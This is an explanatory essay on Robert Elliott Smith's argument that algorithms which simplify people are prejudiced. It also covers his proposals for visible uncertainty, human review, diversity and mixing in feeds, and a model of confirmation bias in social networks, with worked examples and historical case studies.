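# Robert Elliott Smith's proposals for building and governing less prejudiced algorithms

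## What Smith means by a prejudiced algorithm

Robert Elliott Smith is a computer scientist at University College London (UCL) who argues that algorithms are prejudiced and proposes several ways to make them less so. Here, an algorithm is a computer procedure that sorts, scores or recommends, such as one that picks the posts in a news feed, ranks loan applicants, or matches a face on a camera to a face in a database. Smith traces the prejudice to the basic way these procedures work, whereas most public worry concerns the data that go into them or the people who build them. He bases his remedies on that diagnosis.

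Smith grew up in Birmingham, Alabama, during the desegregation of its schools, and has worked in artificial intelligence for more than thirty years. He specializes in evolutionary algorithms, which keep a population of candidate solutions, recombine the better ones and discard the worse. Byte the Book's *Profile* credits him with helping to create software that learns fighter jet maneuvers, describes the behavior of immune systems, and suggests how social networks spread political polarization. He co-founded UCL's Centre for Decision-Making Uncertainty and BOXARR, a company whose software helps engineers cope with very complex industrial projects. Digital Catapult's *Robert Smith* describes his work overseeing the AI team and AI Ethics Committee at that British technology innovation center.

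Smith presents his views to general readers mainly in *Rage Inside the Machine* (2019). Most of the book is a history of probability theory, the bell curve, evolutionary theory and intelligence testing, which scientists learned to use to measure people and then to rank them. Heynen (2020), in *Biometric Aesthetics*, cites the critic Allan Sekula's observation that people increasingly saw the bell curve's symmetry as an expression of beauty, health, normality and morality. The last three chapters of Smith's book discuss complexity, the value of diversity, and how the field should move forward.

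### The argument from simplification

Smith put the argument most briefly in a podcast interview, The Purple Principle's *Social Media & Partisanship* (2020). Recommending a purchase or a date, he said, comes down to "reducing people to a tractable number of variables" and then computing with those. And "to prejudge means to simplify and generalize". Set out as premises, in a layout that is not Smith's, the argument runs:

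1. To compute anything about people, an algorithm must first reduce each of them to a manageable number of features. A feature is one measured variable, such as age or a click, that stands for part of a person.
2. To reduce a person to a few variables and generalize from those is to prejudge that person.
3. So algorithms that sort or score people are prejudiced, whoever wrote them and whatever the writers intended.

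Smith uses "prejudice" to mean judging a person in advance from a few variables, whether or not anyone feels hatred or intends harm. This definition shows that algorithms prejudge, but not why that is bad. Smith's argument for that is historical. He told the podcast that quantifying people has never been very far from "intolerances and bigotries".

In 1987, when Smith was a doctoral student, a stranger in a Birmingham bar overheard him explaining his research to a date and responded, "Heil Hitler, pal!" Smith recalled believing at the time that technology has no morals and only its users do, a view he now calls "slightly irresponsible".

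The more familiar explanations for prejudiced algorithms are biased data and biased programmers. Software that analyzes faces makes more mistakes with women of color if its developers trained it mostly on photographs of white men. A programmer may also write a personal dislike into the rules. A hypothetical lender (the example is not Smith's) shows what he adds to these explanations. It scores applicants on income, debts and years at their present address. If its records understate how often people in one district repay, better records will correct the scores. If a programmer marked the district down out of spite, a reviewer can remove the rule. But even with accurate records and a fair programmer, two applicants with identical entries can have different prospects. One has just qualified as a nurse and starts a hospital job next month, while the other is about to be out of work. They get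 the same score, and neither correcting the records nor removing a spiteful rule would help the nurse.

In symbols (again, not Smith's), let φ(p) be the list of features recorded for person p, and let f be the rule that turns a list into a score. If φ(a) = φ(b), then f(φ(a)) = f(φ(b)), however different a and b are in life. Better data about past borrowers improve f but don't add the features that φ leaves out.

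Smith acknowledges the other two causes. In an opinion piece for the British magazine The Big Issue, *Face recognition tech is everywhere but it has prejudices it won't admit to*, he blames "flaws in design and biases in the data" for racist results. But if part of the prejudice comes from the reduction itself, cleaning the data and retraining the staff will not remove all of it. Someone also has to record more about each person, let less depend on the output, or change the setting where the output is used.

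### Bertillon and the two Will Wests

Smith uses Alphonse Bertillon's identification system as a historical example. In 1882 Bertillon introduced the mug shot, along with a set of body measurements meant to identify each offender uniquely. According to the article, a Black man named Will West entered the prison at Leavenworth, Kansas, in 1903 and found another Black man there with the same name and measurements. The prison's files identified each person by eleven numbers, so they could not be used to distinguish the two men. Smith says such errors are inevitable because measures of how people look always generalize about them, and that these errors led fingerprints to rapidly replace Bertillon's system.

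The story is famous among fingerprint examiners, and the Florida Department of Law Enforcement's *History of Friction Ridge Skin* still tells it as fact, but the evidence contradicts parts of it. Both men existed, and a clerk at Leavenworth measured William West in September 1901 and Will West in May 1903. Wilder and Wentworth's *Personal Identification* (1918) prints both sets of measurements. Of the eleven, three agree exactly, five differ by a millimeter, one by seven millimeters and two by a centimeter. Wilder and Wentworth thought the two sets could easily have come from one man measured twice. Dickinson College's *Fingerprints*, a page that draws on the historian Simon Cole, disagrees. It says the seven-millimeter difference, in foot length, was well beyond what Bertillon's rules allowed, and that officials glossed over it.

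It is uncertain whether the scene in the record office took place. Olsen (1987), in *A Fingerprint Fable*, points out that the clerk did not fingerprint the two men until October 1905 and later wrote two articles on identification without mentioning them. Olsen found no printed account before 1918, but Volckeryck and fellow examiners, in the forum thread *Fact or Fiction*, found a newspaper version from December 1907. They also found that Leavenworth staff recorded an inmate's Bertillon measurements in 1924, which is hard to reconcile with a rapid replacement of the Bertillon system. Prison records also suggest that the Wests were related. The two men wrote to the same family members, and a fellow inmate said they were twins.

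If Cole's account is right, the case is a poor example of Smith's point, because people failed to tell the men apart even though their numbers were different. Dickinson College connects the legend's appeal to a belief that members of racial minorities all look alike, which is ordinary human prejudice.

Bertillon's purpose fits awkwardly too. He wanted to give everyone "an individuality that is certain, durable, invariable", as quoted by History News Network. A system for telling people apart can confuse two of them, but it makes no prediction about either. Smith's other example from the period fits better. The Italian criminologist Cesare Lombroso measured faces and inferred from them how likely their owners were to commit crimes, which is both reducing and generalizing. Smith holds that today's face recognition relies on simplified metrics "not unlike" those of both men. Heynen compared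 early biometrics with current textbooks on face recognition and found continuities but also important shifts, so today's face recognition does descend from early biometrics but only partly resembles it.

### When does simplifying wrong someone?

All judgment involves simplifying, whether a doctor is reading a chart, a teacher is marking an exam, or a jury is hearing about a small part of someone's life. If reducing and generalizing is prejudice, then everyone is prejudiced all the time, and calling an algorithm prejudiced doesn't identify anything wrong with algorithms in particular.

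Smith told The Purple Principle that AI is useful and can do good, and that he objects to its incautious use. In his account, simplification becomes dangerous when it concerns people and sorts them by race, religion, gender or party. He adds in the Big Issue article that nobody can question an algorithm as they could question an eyewitness. These remarks narrow his criticism, but they do not amount to a test for telling a harmless simplification from a harmful one.

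Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) come closer to a test in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*. They use a formal model of prediction to prove that simplicity "transforms disadvantage into bias against the disadvantaged group". The result applies to any process that produces simple models, and they link it to the psychology of stereotypes.

A small calculation, neither theirs nor Smith's, shows how this can happen. Suppose that, among borrowers with steady work, 90% of those with savings repay and 50% of those without savings do, and that these rates are the same in two groups, A and B. In group A, 80% have savings; in the poorer group B, 40% do. A lender who asks about savings learns nothing more by asking about the group. If the lender doesn't ask about savings, however, steady workers in group A repay at a rate of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82%, and those in group B at 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 66%.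 Group membership now helps predict repayment, and a lender who uses it lowers its estimate for every member of group B, including the 40% who have savings and a 90% chance of repaying.

This supports Smith's argument by explaining why simplifying can wrong people even when nobody means them harm. Simplifying discards the facts that would have set them apart, and a group label takes the place of those facts. But the example also supports his opponents' case, because a longer form would fix the problem. A human loan officer who never asks about savings makes the same mistake, so whether the person or the program simplifies more has to be settled case by case.

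A recommender system can use thousands of features, and a language model can process an applicant's whole letter. Smith's definition rests on the phrase "a small number of variables", which does not describe such systems well. Smith replied in the 2020 interview that AI is complex in its scale and speed but "at its root, it's highly simplifying". The Big Issue article similarly claims that mathematical and computational techniques now hide the simplifications without removing them.

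I would put it more narrowly than Smith does.

The reply holds for some kinds of loss but not others. Collecting more clicks still records only clicks, a letter contains only what the applicant chose to write, and a lender usually wants a single score, which can be the same for very different people. However much data there is, a prediction about one applicant still comes from how similar applicants behaved. But with thousands of features, two people rarely have identical records, so the confusion in the Will West story becomes unlikely. Smith's evidence about language is also dated. In 2020 he called the output of the translate buttons on Twitter and Facebook terrible, and machine translation has improved greatly since.

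Smith's claim about hiding is better supported. Anyone can still find the seven millimeters by comparing the Wests' eleven numbers, but that kind of check is impossible for a model with thousands of features.

Online media offer people a few simple actions, such as liking and sharing, and Smith also told the podcast that people who use them all day start "behaving like algorithms". Larger models would not obviously fix this. Doctorow (2019), in a Boing Boing review of *Rage Inside the Machine*, took the book's main point to be that designers make prediction easier by making people more predictable. If so, a model's accuracy is weak evidence that it has captured what people are like, because people may have changed to fit the model. Smith offers the effect as an observation and gives no measurements of it in the interview.

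### How reviewers took the remedies

Reviewers said more about the problems Smith identifies than about his solutions. In *Robert Elliott Smith*, a review for a journal of evolutionary computing, Magdy (2021) agreed that reducing tasks to features, which Smith calls "atoms", can be problematic. Magdy expected later work on AI to quote a few paragraphs of the final chapter because they sum up where AI stands and how to move forward, but did not describe their recommendations. Anthony Finkelstein, then a scientific adviser on national security to the British government, praised the book in an endorsement, writing that it "eschews easy solutions". SoBrief's *Rage Inside the Machine*, a web summary, reports that a few readers wanted more concrete solutions.

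Smith's solutions are spread across his book, interviews, articles and research papers, and they fall into three groups. He wants software to keep uncertainty visible, including uncertainty that no probability can express, and to leave judgment to people. He wants designers to aim for diversity, meaning the presence of many different views, and for mixing, meaning contact between the people who hold them. He also wants algorithmic media to be transparent and the companies behind them to be regulated as media companies.

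## Keeping uncertainty visible and leaving the decision to people

Economists use "risk" to mean uncertainty that people can express as known or estimable probabilities. A casino knows how often its roulette wheel will land on red, and an insurer can estimate from past claims how many houses will burn next year. Under radical uncertainty, nobody can give meaningful probabilities, because the possible outcomes or the right model are unknown. It is also called Knightian or Keynesian uncertainty, after the economists Frank Knight, who drew the distinction in 1921, and John Maynard Keynes, who drew a similar one. In Dow's summary of Knight, there is "no frequency distribution on which to base a probability estimate". Kay (2022), in *Ergodicity*, gives the example of President Obama deciding whether to order the raid on Osama bin Laden's compound. Obama had to decide without a record of similar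 compounds from which to estimate a probability.

Smith thinks that both economists and AI researchers have come to treat radical uncertainty as if it were risk. Hodgson's *The Eclipse of the Uncertainty Concept in Mainstream Economics* (2011) provides some evidence of this for economics. He searched the leading journals and found that mentions of uncertainty in Knight's and Keynes's sense fell rapidly from the 1950s, which he links partly to the growing use of formal mathematics.

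### The 2016 paper

Smith (2016) argues in *Idealizations of Uncertainty, and Lessons from Artificial Intelligence* that AI and economics share this problem. In the discussion version, Smith (2015) wrote that economists often acknowledge Knight's distinction and then ignore it by assuming that every decision-maker has subjective probabilities, or numerical degrees of belief. The statistician Leonard Savage gave the assumption its standard form in 1954. An economist who gives an investor in a model a 0.3 degree of belief that a currency will collapse can calculate with that number just as an actuary calculates with fire statistics, even if nobody has any statistics on such collapses.

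Smith denies that this describes real people. In a blog post about the paper, *Uncertainty has become a Wishful Mnemonic*, he writes that "the world isn't uncertain, we are uncertain about the world". A theory of uncertainty is therefore about minds, and he says much of the evidence about minds goes against probabilities. The paper cites Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, which they devised to explain choices that Savage's kind of theory rules out.

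Smith calls the word "uncertainty" a wishful mnemonic when programmers or economists use it for a probability. The computer scientist Drew McDermott coined that phrase in the 1970s for a word that describes something human but is applied to a computation nobody has shown to resemble it.

Rosa (2026), in *Can machines be uncertain?*, gives a reason to think the likeness is at best partial. Maria, a student, knows that the solar system has eight planets but does not know what they are. Her teacher asks which is the largest. Maria is uncertain, but she has no degree of belief that it is Jupiter, because she has never heard of Jupiter. She has no list of possible answers to assign probabilities to.

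Rosa is more willing than Smith to attribute uncertainty to machines. A diagnostic program might store the claim that a patient has a disease together with the number 0.9. Rosa would count this as the program's own uncertainty if the number has the right effects on the program's processing. For instance, when asked whether the patient is free of the disease, the program should return 0.1, not 1. On that view, an engineer could show that a program's uncertainty resembles a person's in some cases, and the word "uncertainty" would no longer be merely wishful.

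Smith draws his historical evidence from expert systems, programs that held specialists' knowledge as explicit rules. A medical one might contain the rule that a patient with a fever and a cough has flu. These programs were brittle, failing when a case fell outside their rules, and writing enough rules to cover everything proved intractable. According to Smith, users learned these limits, realized that "you gotta put a person between the AI and the real decision", and came to treat the programs as decision support, software that informs a person's decision.

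In the 2016 paper, Smith extends the lesson to probabilistic systems. Computing probabilities requires first listing the possible futures, which nobody can do under radical uncertainty. He concludes that decisions that rely only on fixed rules or probabilistic models are "bound to be brittle", while human decision-making, "for all its problems", has proved relatively robust.

The expert systems are good evidence that rules fail on unforeseen cases, but they don't show that people handle the same cases well. Smith also concedes that an engineer need not care whether probability describes human thought, as long as the system is useful. His complaint about the word "uncertainty" therefore applies mainly to economists' models of people, and only his objection that rules fail on unforeseen cases applies to a program that scores loans.

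Smith discusses this theme for general readers in his book, in a chapter called "The death of uncertainty". He made the argument more briefly in an earlier blog post, writing that Gerolamo Cardano invented probability in 1564 and that this led to a "misplaced and arrogant belief that we can algorithmically characterize uncertainty", and eventually to eugenics and biased algorithms online. He recommends humility. This account overstates Cardano's influence, since his manuscript on gambling was not printed until 1663, nine years after Pascal and Fermat had worked out the subject in their letters.

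### Two applicants with the same score

A score alone does not show how uncertain the estimate is, as this example, which is not Smith's, illustrates. A lender approves anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is above 0.5, and two applicants, Ada and Ben, both score 0.6. Ada's score comes from 1,000 similar borrowers, of whom 600 repaid. Ben's comes from five, of whom three repaid. The textbook 95% margin of error for a proportion p among n cases is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 0.03 for Ada and 0.43 for Ben.

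Ada's chance of repaying therefore lies between about 0.57 and 0.63, safely above the cut-off. Ben's runs from 0.17 to 1.03. A probability can't exceed 1, so the formula is unreliable with so few cases. Wilson's formula, which is better for small samples, gives 0.23 to 0.88. Both of Ben's ranges include the cut-off of 0.5. If the program prints only "yes" or "no", Ada and Ben look the same. If it also prints the margin, the lender can approve Ada and refer Ben to a loan officer, who can ask him questions.

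The difference matters for prejudice because lenders often have few records about minorities. Gray (2024), in *Speculations on Uncertainty and Humane Algorithms*, describes what Goodman and Flaxman called "uncertainty bias". A cautious lender compares the low end of the range with the cut-off. Ben's low end is far below 0.5, so the lender turns him down. It also turns down most people from any group it knows little about, even if the data isn't biased against them. Gray attributes this partly to the fact that the program has no way to output "I don't know".

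Smith's argument supports referring Ben, but it also gives a reason to distrust the margins. They are reliable only if the lender has grouped borrowers sensibly and next year resembles the years on record. Suppose most of Ada's 1,000 predecessors worked at a car plant, as she does, and the plant closed last month. Her margin is still 0.03, because the formula contains only p and n. The lender would therefore approve Ada automatically and examine Ben with care, although Ada may be in much more financial trouble.

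### The Bayesian reply

Followers of Savage, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, often called Bayesians, would not accept that some uncertainty cannot be expressed as a probability. *De Finetti on Uncertainty* explains their view that a person's probability for any event can be found from the odds at which that person would bet for or against it. On this view, everyone has a probability for everything, so nobody can distinguish risk from uncertainty.

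The argument has force because people who bet inconsistently lose money. For example, someone might pay 60p for a ticket that pays £1 if Ben repays, and another 60p for a ticket that pays £1 if he doesn't. They would spend £1.20 and get back £1 whatever Ben does. To rule out sure losses like this, a person's betting prices must obey the laws of probability. The lender can't avoid betting by pleading ignorance, because approving or refusing Ben is itself a bet on whether he will repay.

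Bayesians can also tell Ada and Ben apart. If they start by treating every repayment rate as equally likely and then update on the records, they find about a 34% chance that the true rate for people like Ben is below 0.5, and almost no chance of that for people like Ada. Probability theory can therefore express this difference, but the lender left it out by printing only 0.6.

Smith answers that there is no evidence people reason this way. That is a fair objection to economists who use Savage's theory to describe behavior, but not to a Bayesian who says only that people ought to be consistent. Savage himself gave a better answer. Kay credits him with distinguishing "small worlds" from "large worlds", and Savage meant his theory for small ones, where a person can list the possibilities in advance. A betting ticket has to name the event it pays on, so Maria could not have priced a ticket on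 Jupiter.

A cautious bettor can also quote two prices, buying the ticket on Ben's repayment at 20p or less and selling it at 90p or more. Nobody can force a sure loss on this bettor, and the gap between the prices shows how little the bettor knows. The Bayesian reply is strong when the question is fixed, as it is for Ben's loan, but weak when the danger is one that nobody thought to list.

### Programs that can say "I don't know"

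Gray's proposals for "humane algorithms" come close to what Smith wants. BASH-GN, a tool that estimates a patient's risk of sleep apnea, might return "30.9% - low risk". Gray would have such a tool return a range. A doctor could rely on a range of 29% to 33%, but would know to ignore the tool if the range were 5% to 95%. Gray also prefers "31 out of 100" to "31%", because a patient might take the percentage to mean 31% of nights. Patients would be able to give imprecise answers too, so someone who has been coughing for "at least three weeks but no more than two months" could enter that instead of inventing an exact figure.

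Engineers call it abstention when a program declines to answer and passes the case on. The simplest rule is to refer a case whenever the chance of a wrong decision is greater than c, the cost of a referral divided by the cost of a wrong decision. At c = 0.2, the program would refer both Ada and Ben, since each has an estimated 40% chance of defaulting. This rule finds close calls, but the program also has to use the margin to find cases with thin evidence.

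Another method produces a prediction set, a list of answers that contains the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. In the version called conformal prediction, an engineer sets aside, say, 99 past cases with known outcomes and scores how badly each true outcome fitted the program's prediction. The engineer then takes the 90th smallest of these scores as a limit. For a new loan applicant, the set includes every outcome whose score is within the limit. If the set includes both "repays" and "defaults", the program has no useful answer and a person should take over.

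The 90% rate holds even if the program's model is wrong, which answers part of Smith's objection. But it fails if new applicants differ systematically from the old ones, as they would after the plant closed. It is also an average over all applicants, so the rate for a small group can be much lower. Someone still has to list the possible outcomes.

Language models answer open questions, for which no such list exists. Gray hopes that a model able to express what it doesn't know would stop inventing facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) traces part of the problem to how developers score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a wild guess scores higher on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a confidence level t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake.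 At t = 0.75 the model loses three points for a mistake, so guessing raises its expected score only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko et al., 2025) tested 20 language models on questions that a careful person would decline to answer, such as ones with false premises or missing details. Larger models were little better at declining, and extra training in reasoning made models worse at it, by 24% on average. Developers have since released much stronger models, but the result shows that models can get better at answering questions without getting better at recognizing when to decline.

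### When a person takes over

Referring a case to a person only helps if that person does better than the program. Smith discussed the relationship between people and programs in *A.I.: Airplanes and Interdependencies*, written soon after Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019. That plane and the Lion Air plane that had crashed a few months before were both Boeing 737 Maxes. Boeing had given the model more powerful engines and mounted them higher and further forward, which made the nose tend to rise. It compensated with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when it detected a dangerous angle. MCAS took that angle from a single sensor, and Boeing did not describe the software in the crew's manual. Smith classed MCAS as a simple form of AI and concluded that "human insight will always be required".

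He wrote that the sensor's part in the crashes was still unclear. Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, settled this for Flight 302. Africanews' *Ethiopia state investigators releases final report on deadly 2019 Boeing 737* (2022) quotes the country's transport minister as saying that the sensor failed immediately after takeoff and that its false data set off MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilot lost control.

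The role of the crew remains in dispute. According to Flightradar24's *Ethiopian 302 final report*, the Ethiopian investigators concluded that the sole probable cause was the activation of MCAS, and the American and French accident agencies took the highly unusual step of publishing separate comments. According to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, the American agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), held that the crew could have recovered the plane by following existing procedures. In a further statement, the NTSB (2023) objected to several more of the Ethiopian report's findings. The NTSB's view contradicts the early reports Smith relied on, which said the crew had followed the right procedures.

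The essay fits Smith's argument in one respect, because Boeing let software act on one sensor and did not tell the pilots about it. But putting a person between the system and the decision is little use if that person has no practice in taking over. The pilots could not save the plane, and Aviation Week notes that after the Lion Air crash regulators had operators give pilots written instructions about MCAS but no formal training.

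Air France Flight 447, which Gray describes, is harder to reconcile with Smith's proposal. In 2009, the tubes that measure the plane's airspeed iced up over the Atlantic. Without reliable data, the autopilot switched off, leaving the two pilots to fly the plane, much as a program might refer Ben to a loan officer. The pilots, who were not used to flying by hand at 38,000 feet, made a series of errors and stalled the plane, killing everyone on board.

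People can also overrule a machine that is right. Gray's example is the Smiler, a British rollercoaster whose safety system had raised so many false alarms that the operators stopped trusting its warnings. In 2015 they bypassed it, two cars collided, and two riders lost legs. Loan officers who receive too many needless referrals may likewise start approving them without reviewing them.

Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, found similar results in experiments where people online made predictions about criminal defendants and loan applicants with an algorithm's help. The participants could not judge the algorithm's accuracy or their own, and did not rely on the algorithm more when it performed better. They also showed bias in how they used its advice, so a human reviewer can reintroduce prejudice.

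Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The losses came mainly in decision-making tasks. When people were better than the AI to begin with, the combination beat both. This suggests referring a case to a person when they can find out something the program cannot, such as whether Ada still has a job, and not merely because the program is uncertain.

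People cannot check everything. Smith admits in his Big Issue article that careful human evaluation of images is "increasingly impractical" because there are so many of them.

### What has changed since Smith wrote

Some of what Smith said about the limits of AI is out of date, including his low opinion of machine translation. In 2019 he mocked an algorithm that had placed an unsuitable advertisement in his wife's article about overtourism and the damage done by cruise ships, and said that such algorithms "read" text without understanding it. A current language model can easily tell that the article is critical of cruise ships, whether or not that counts as understanding. The 2016 paper's claim that AI depends on a complete list of future possibilities describes a Go-playing program better than it describes one that writes prose.

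Smith said in Fest's *The importance of science communication* (2020) that he expected a two-tier system in which people with money would get human doctors and lawyers and everyone else would get inferior machines. That fear depends on the machines staying inferior, which is less safe to assume now than it was in 2020.

AI has advanced furthest on problems whose answers someone can check. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs that a computer checked, and AI has solved much harder problems since. Brittleness does little damage in such work because the checker rejects failed attempts. Nobody can check a loan decision or a medical diagnosis this way when it is made.

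Smith's warning therefore remains more convincing for decisions of that kind. But his claim in the 737 Max essay that human insight will "always" be required doesn't follow, because some of the limits he described in 2019 and 2020 have already changed.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives a reason for involving people that depends less on what machines can't do. He told Skeptic that an AI will always be uncertain about what humans want, partly because people's goals aren't fixed, and that a machine with this uncertainty can be taught. Even a program that perfectly predicted whether Ben would repay would not determine how much risk the lender ought to take on him.

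## Designing for diversity and mixing

American cable news is diverse, since Fox News and MSNBC give very different accounts of the same events. But Smith told The Purple Principle that the channels "don't mix their audiences". A diverse but unmixed population can become polarized, meaning it divides into lasting camps with opposed opinions.

Smith's argument for diversity comes from engineering. Aircraft designers often back up a mechanical system with an electrical one and a hydraulic one. Three identical hydraulic systems could all fail from one overlooked flaw, but an electrical system is unlikely to share it. Smith thinks governments should combine different strategies for the same reason.

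Smith's argument for mixing comes from his childhood in Birmingham, where officials bused Black children to his elementary school to end segregation. He says he grew up in a very racist environment, and he was afraid of the Black children. When white children bullied him, a Black classmate told him that he would be beaten down his whole life if he didn't hold his head up. Smith still counts this among the most influential experiences of his life.

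The aircraft argument does not support mixing. Backup systems work partly because engineers keep them apart, so a fault in the hydraulics can't spread to the electrics. Fox and MSNBC are separate in much the same way. The Birmingham story does support mixing, but it is one man's memory of children who met in person every day. Smith says in the same interview that communication becomes more dangerous the further it gets from face-to-face contact, so a stranger's post in a news feed may not have the effect his classmate had.

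### Keeping variety in a population of solutions

In a 2019 blog post, *Beware Trump's A.I.*, Smith called for algorithms that favor adaptability over "rigid and simple-minded optimization". The post does not explain how to build them, but his research on evolutionary algorithms offers one method.

An evolutionary algorithm that rewards only the highest score tends to fill its population with near-copies of one solution. If the problem then changes, the population has no alternatives to draw on. Fitness sharing prevents this by splitting the reward for each kind of solution among the members that use it. Suppose (the numbers are not Smith's) that a population has 90 members, and one kind of solution earns 10 points while another earns 5. Without sharing, the 10-point kind takes over. With sharing, the population settles at 60 members of the 10-point kind and 30 of the other, because each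 member then earns the same reward (10/60 = 5/30).

In *Searching for Diverse, Cooperative Populations with Genetic Algorithms* (1993), Smith, Stephanie Forrest and Alan Perelson reported a similar effect in a simple model of the immune system. An immune system needs antibodies against many different invaders, so it cannot rely on a single best one. Their program repeatedly picked an invader at random, drew a sample of antibodies, and rewarded the best match in the sample. Antibodies of a common type had to compete with their own copies for the reward, while a rare antibody could win whenever its invader came up. The population stayed diverse even though the program had no explicit rule for splitting rewards.

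A news feed could use the same idea by giving a post less credit the more it resembled what a user had already seen, though Smith did not propose this in the podcast. Each user would see more variety, but Fox and MSNBC viewers might still see entirely different posts, so the feed would not necessarily mix the two audiences.

### What Smith asks of platforms and users

Smith's main request to the platforms is for a less personalized feed, one that relies less on data about each user to choose what that user sees. He told the podcast The Purple Principle that the large companies should look into running such a feed as a public service, with the message to users, "I'm going to show you news that you don't usually want." The host compared this to the Fairness Doctrine, a former American rule for broadcasters.

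He also asks users to withhold the data that make targeting possible. When Facebook asked its users to accept new terms, Smith's blog post *Save the World With the New Facebook T&Cs* urged them to refuse every optional use of their data, including targeted advertising, face recognition, and the use of their religious views, political views and the gender of partners they prefer. He argued that targeting divides people by showing them different parts of the world, which leads them to see the world differently. But a platform can still rank posts by what a user clicks on, so refusing these permissions does not guarantee a more varied feed.

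Smith also advises users to read an article before sharing it, add a detailed comment, and get to know the authors they share. More controversially, he suggests unblocking people. He accepts that users have to block trolls and dangerously offensive people, but admits that he had also blocked some people merely because what they said didn't fit his worldview. He argues that unblocking such people lets information flow to a user and then on to others, because each user is part of the network's structure.

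### A model of biased agents

In the Facebook post, Smith based his advice on unpublished mathematical work led by one of his students. The description fits a model that Sikder, Smith and colleagues first set out in *When facts fail* (2018). They published a revised version in *A minimalistic model of bias, polarization and misinformation in social networks* (2020).

The model has n agents, each linked to k neighbors. The agents are trying to learn whether a true statement, such as "global warming is happening", is true or false. Each agent starts with one signal, such as a news story, which is correct with probability p > 1/2. At every step, the agents pass all the signals they have collected to their neighbors. An agent's signal mix is the share of its signals that are correct, and the agent believes the statement if this share is above 1/2.

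A fraction f of the agents have confirmation bias. When a biased agent receives a signal that contradicts its opinion, with probability q it rejects the signal, replaces it with one it agrees with, and passes on the replacement. Sikder and colleagues intend this to represent both people who dismiss unwelcome news and personalized feeds that filter it out.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an agent has a signal mix of 0.6 and four neighbors whose mixes average 0.4. If the agent is unbiased, its new mix is (0.6 + 4 × 0.4)/5 = 0.44, and it changes its mind. If it is biased with q = 0.5, it replaces half of its neighbors' incorrect signals, which raises their average from 0.4 to 0.7. Its new mix is then (0.6 + 4 × 0.7)/5 = 0.68, so the same signals from its neighbors leave it more confident than before.

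With no biased agents, everyone ends up with the same mix, the average of the n original signals. In a large network, this average is almost certain to be above 1/2. With even a few biased agents, the substituted signals eventually swamp the original ones, and the average mix among unbiased agents equals Y, the share of biased agents who believe the truth.

If q is above 1/2, biased agents reject most of the unwelcome signals they receive and never change their first opinion. Both camps survive unless all the biased agents happened to start on the same side. If q is below 1/2, a large majority of biased agents can convert the rest. A biased agent who believes the truth has a long-run mix of (1 − q)Y + q, and one who doesn't has a mix of (1 − q)Y. Setting each of these equal to 1/2 gives two limits:

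- Below Y = (1 − 2q)/(2(1 − q)), the believers give up, and the network reaches a false consensus.
- Above Y = 1/(2(1 − q)), the disbelievers give up, and the network reaches a true consensus.

Both camps remain if the share of biased agents who start out right is between the two limits. At q = 0.2 the limits are 0.375 and 0.625, so the network reaches a true consensus if 70% of biased agents start out right and a false one if only 30% do. Both versions of the paper swap the two limits in the equation that summarizes this result.

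A small biased minority can therefore mislead everyone. Suppose p = 0.6, n = 1,000 and q is above 1/2, so biased agents keep their first opinion. Without any biased agents, the long-run mix has a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4/1,000), or about 0.015, and the chance that it falls below 1/2, giving a false majority view, is less than one in ten billion. If 10% of the agents are biased, only their 100 original signals count. The standard deviation rises to √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or about 0.049, and the chance of a false majority view to about 2%.

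Adding a few more biased agents can improve accuracy, the expected share of unbiased agents who believe the truth, because it makes the pollster's sample larger. But biased agents also divide the unbiased ones, whose individual mixes spread around the average x with a variance of about fq²x(1 − x)/k. Sikder and colleagues found that accuracy is highest at an intermediate value of f.

A rough calculation, not in the paper but based on its formulas, shows the size of this effect. With n = 1,000, k = 8, p = 0.53 and q = 1, accuracy is about 58% when 1% of agents are biased, 66% when 9% are, and 59% when half are. With no biased agents it is 97%. A little bias is therefore better than even less bias, but far worse than none.

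### Does opening up connections help?

Smith told the podcast that "our studies have definitely shown" the benefits of opening up connectivity. The variance formula partly supports this, since the variance falls as k rises. If the average mix is 0.6, q is 1 and half the agents are biased, about 21% of unbiased agents hold the minority view when everyone has 8 neighbors, compared with about 5% when everyone has 32. With more neighbors, an unbiased agent has more ways to get information that biased agents haven't altered.

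But extra connections pull agents toward the average whether or not it is right. In the 2% of cases where the average falls on the wrong side of 1/2, extra connections lead more agents to believe something false. They don't make those cases rarer, because the 2% does not depend on k.

The model only partly supports the less personalized feed. Such a feed would lower q and reduce polarization, but once q falls below 1/2, one camp can convert the other and eliminate its signals. Sikder and colleagues found that networks with low f and low q are the most unstable. This is a problem for Smith, who values diversity as well as mixing, because a well-mixed network can end up with no diversity. The model also measures polarization as the share of agents who hold the minority opinion, so even friendly disagreement counts as polarization.

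Sikder and colleagues tested the model on survey data from more than 2,900 US counties. They used the share of residents who discussed global warming with friends and family to represent k, and broadband access to represent f, after controlling for its effect on discussion. Because people who believe in global warming may discuss it more, the researchers used an index of community life, including attendance at public meetings, to isolate differences in discussion that had other causes. Broadband had a direct coefficient of −1.7 on the share of residents who believed global warming was happening, and an indirect coefficient of +2.7 through discussion. The researchers report the negative direct effect in the main text, but the total of about +1.0 only in the supplement.

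These signs match the model's predictions, but broadband access is a loose stand-in for confirmation bias. The regression also leaves out party allegiance, although Sikder and colleagues found that it helped explain belief in global warming. They say their model accounts for 65% of the variation between counties, but that figure includes the contributions of age, income, education and population.

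They drew three policy conclusions in the 2018 version. Debunking leads to an arms race between biased camps, which may balance the debate at first but soon adds to polarization. Connecting unbiased people to one another works better, because information can then bypass the biased ones. They thought the most promising approach was to raise p by removing false stories and supplying reliable ones, though they admitted that the two are hard to tell apart. Smith's advice to unblock people fits the second conclusion only if those people are open-minded.

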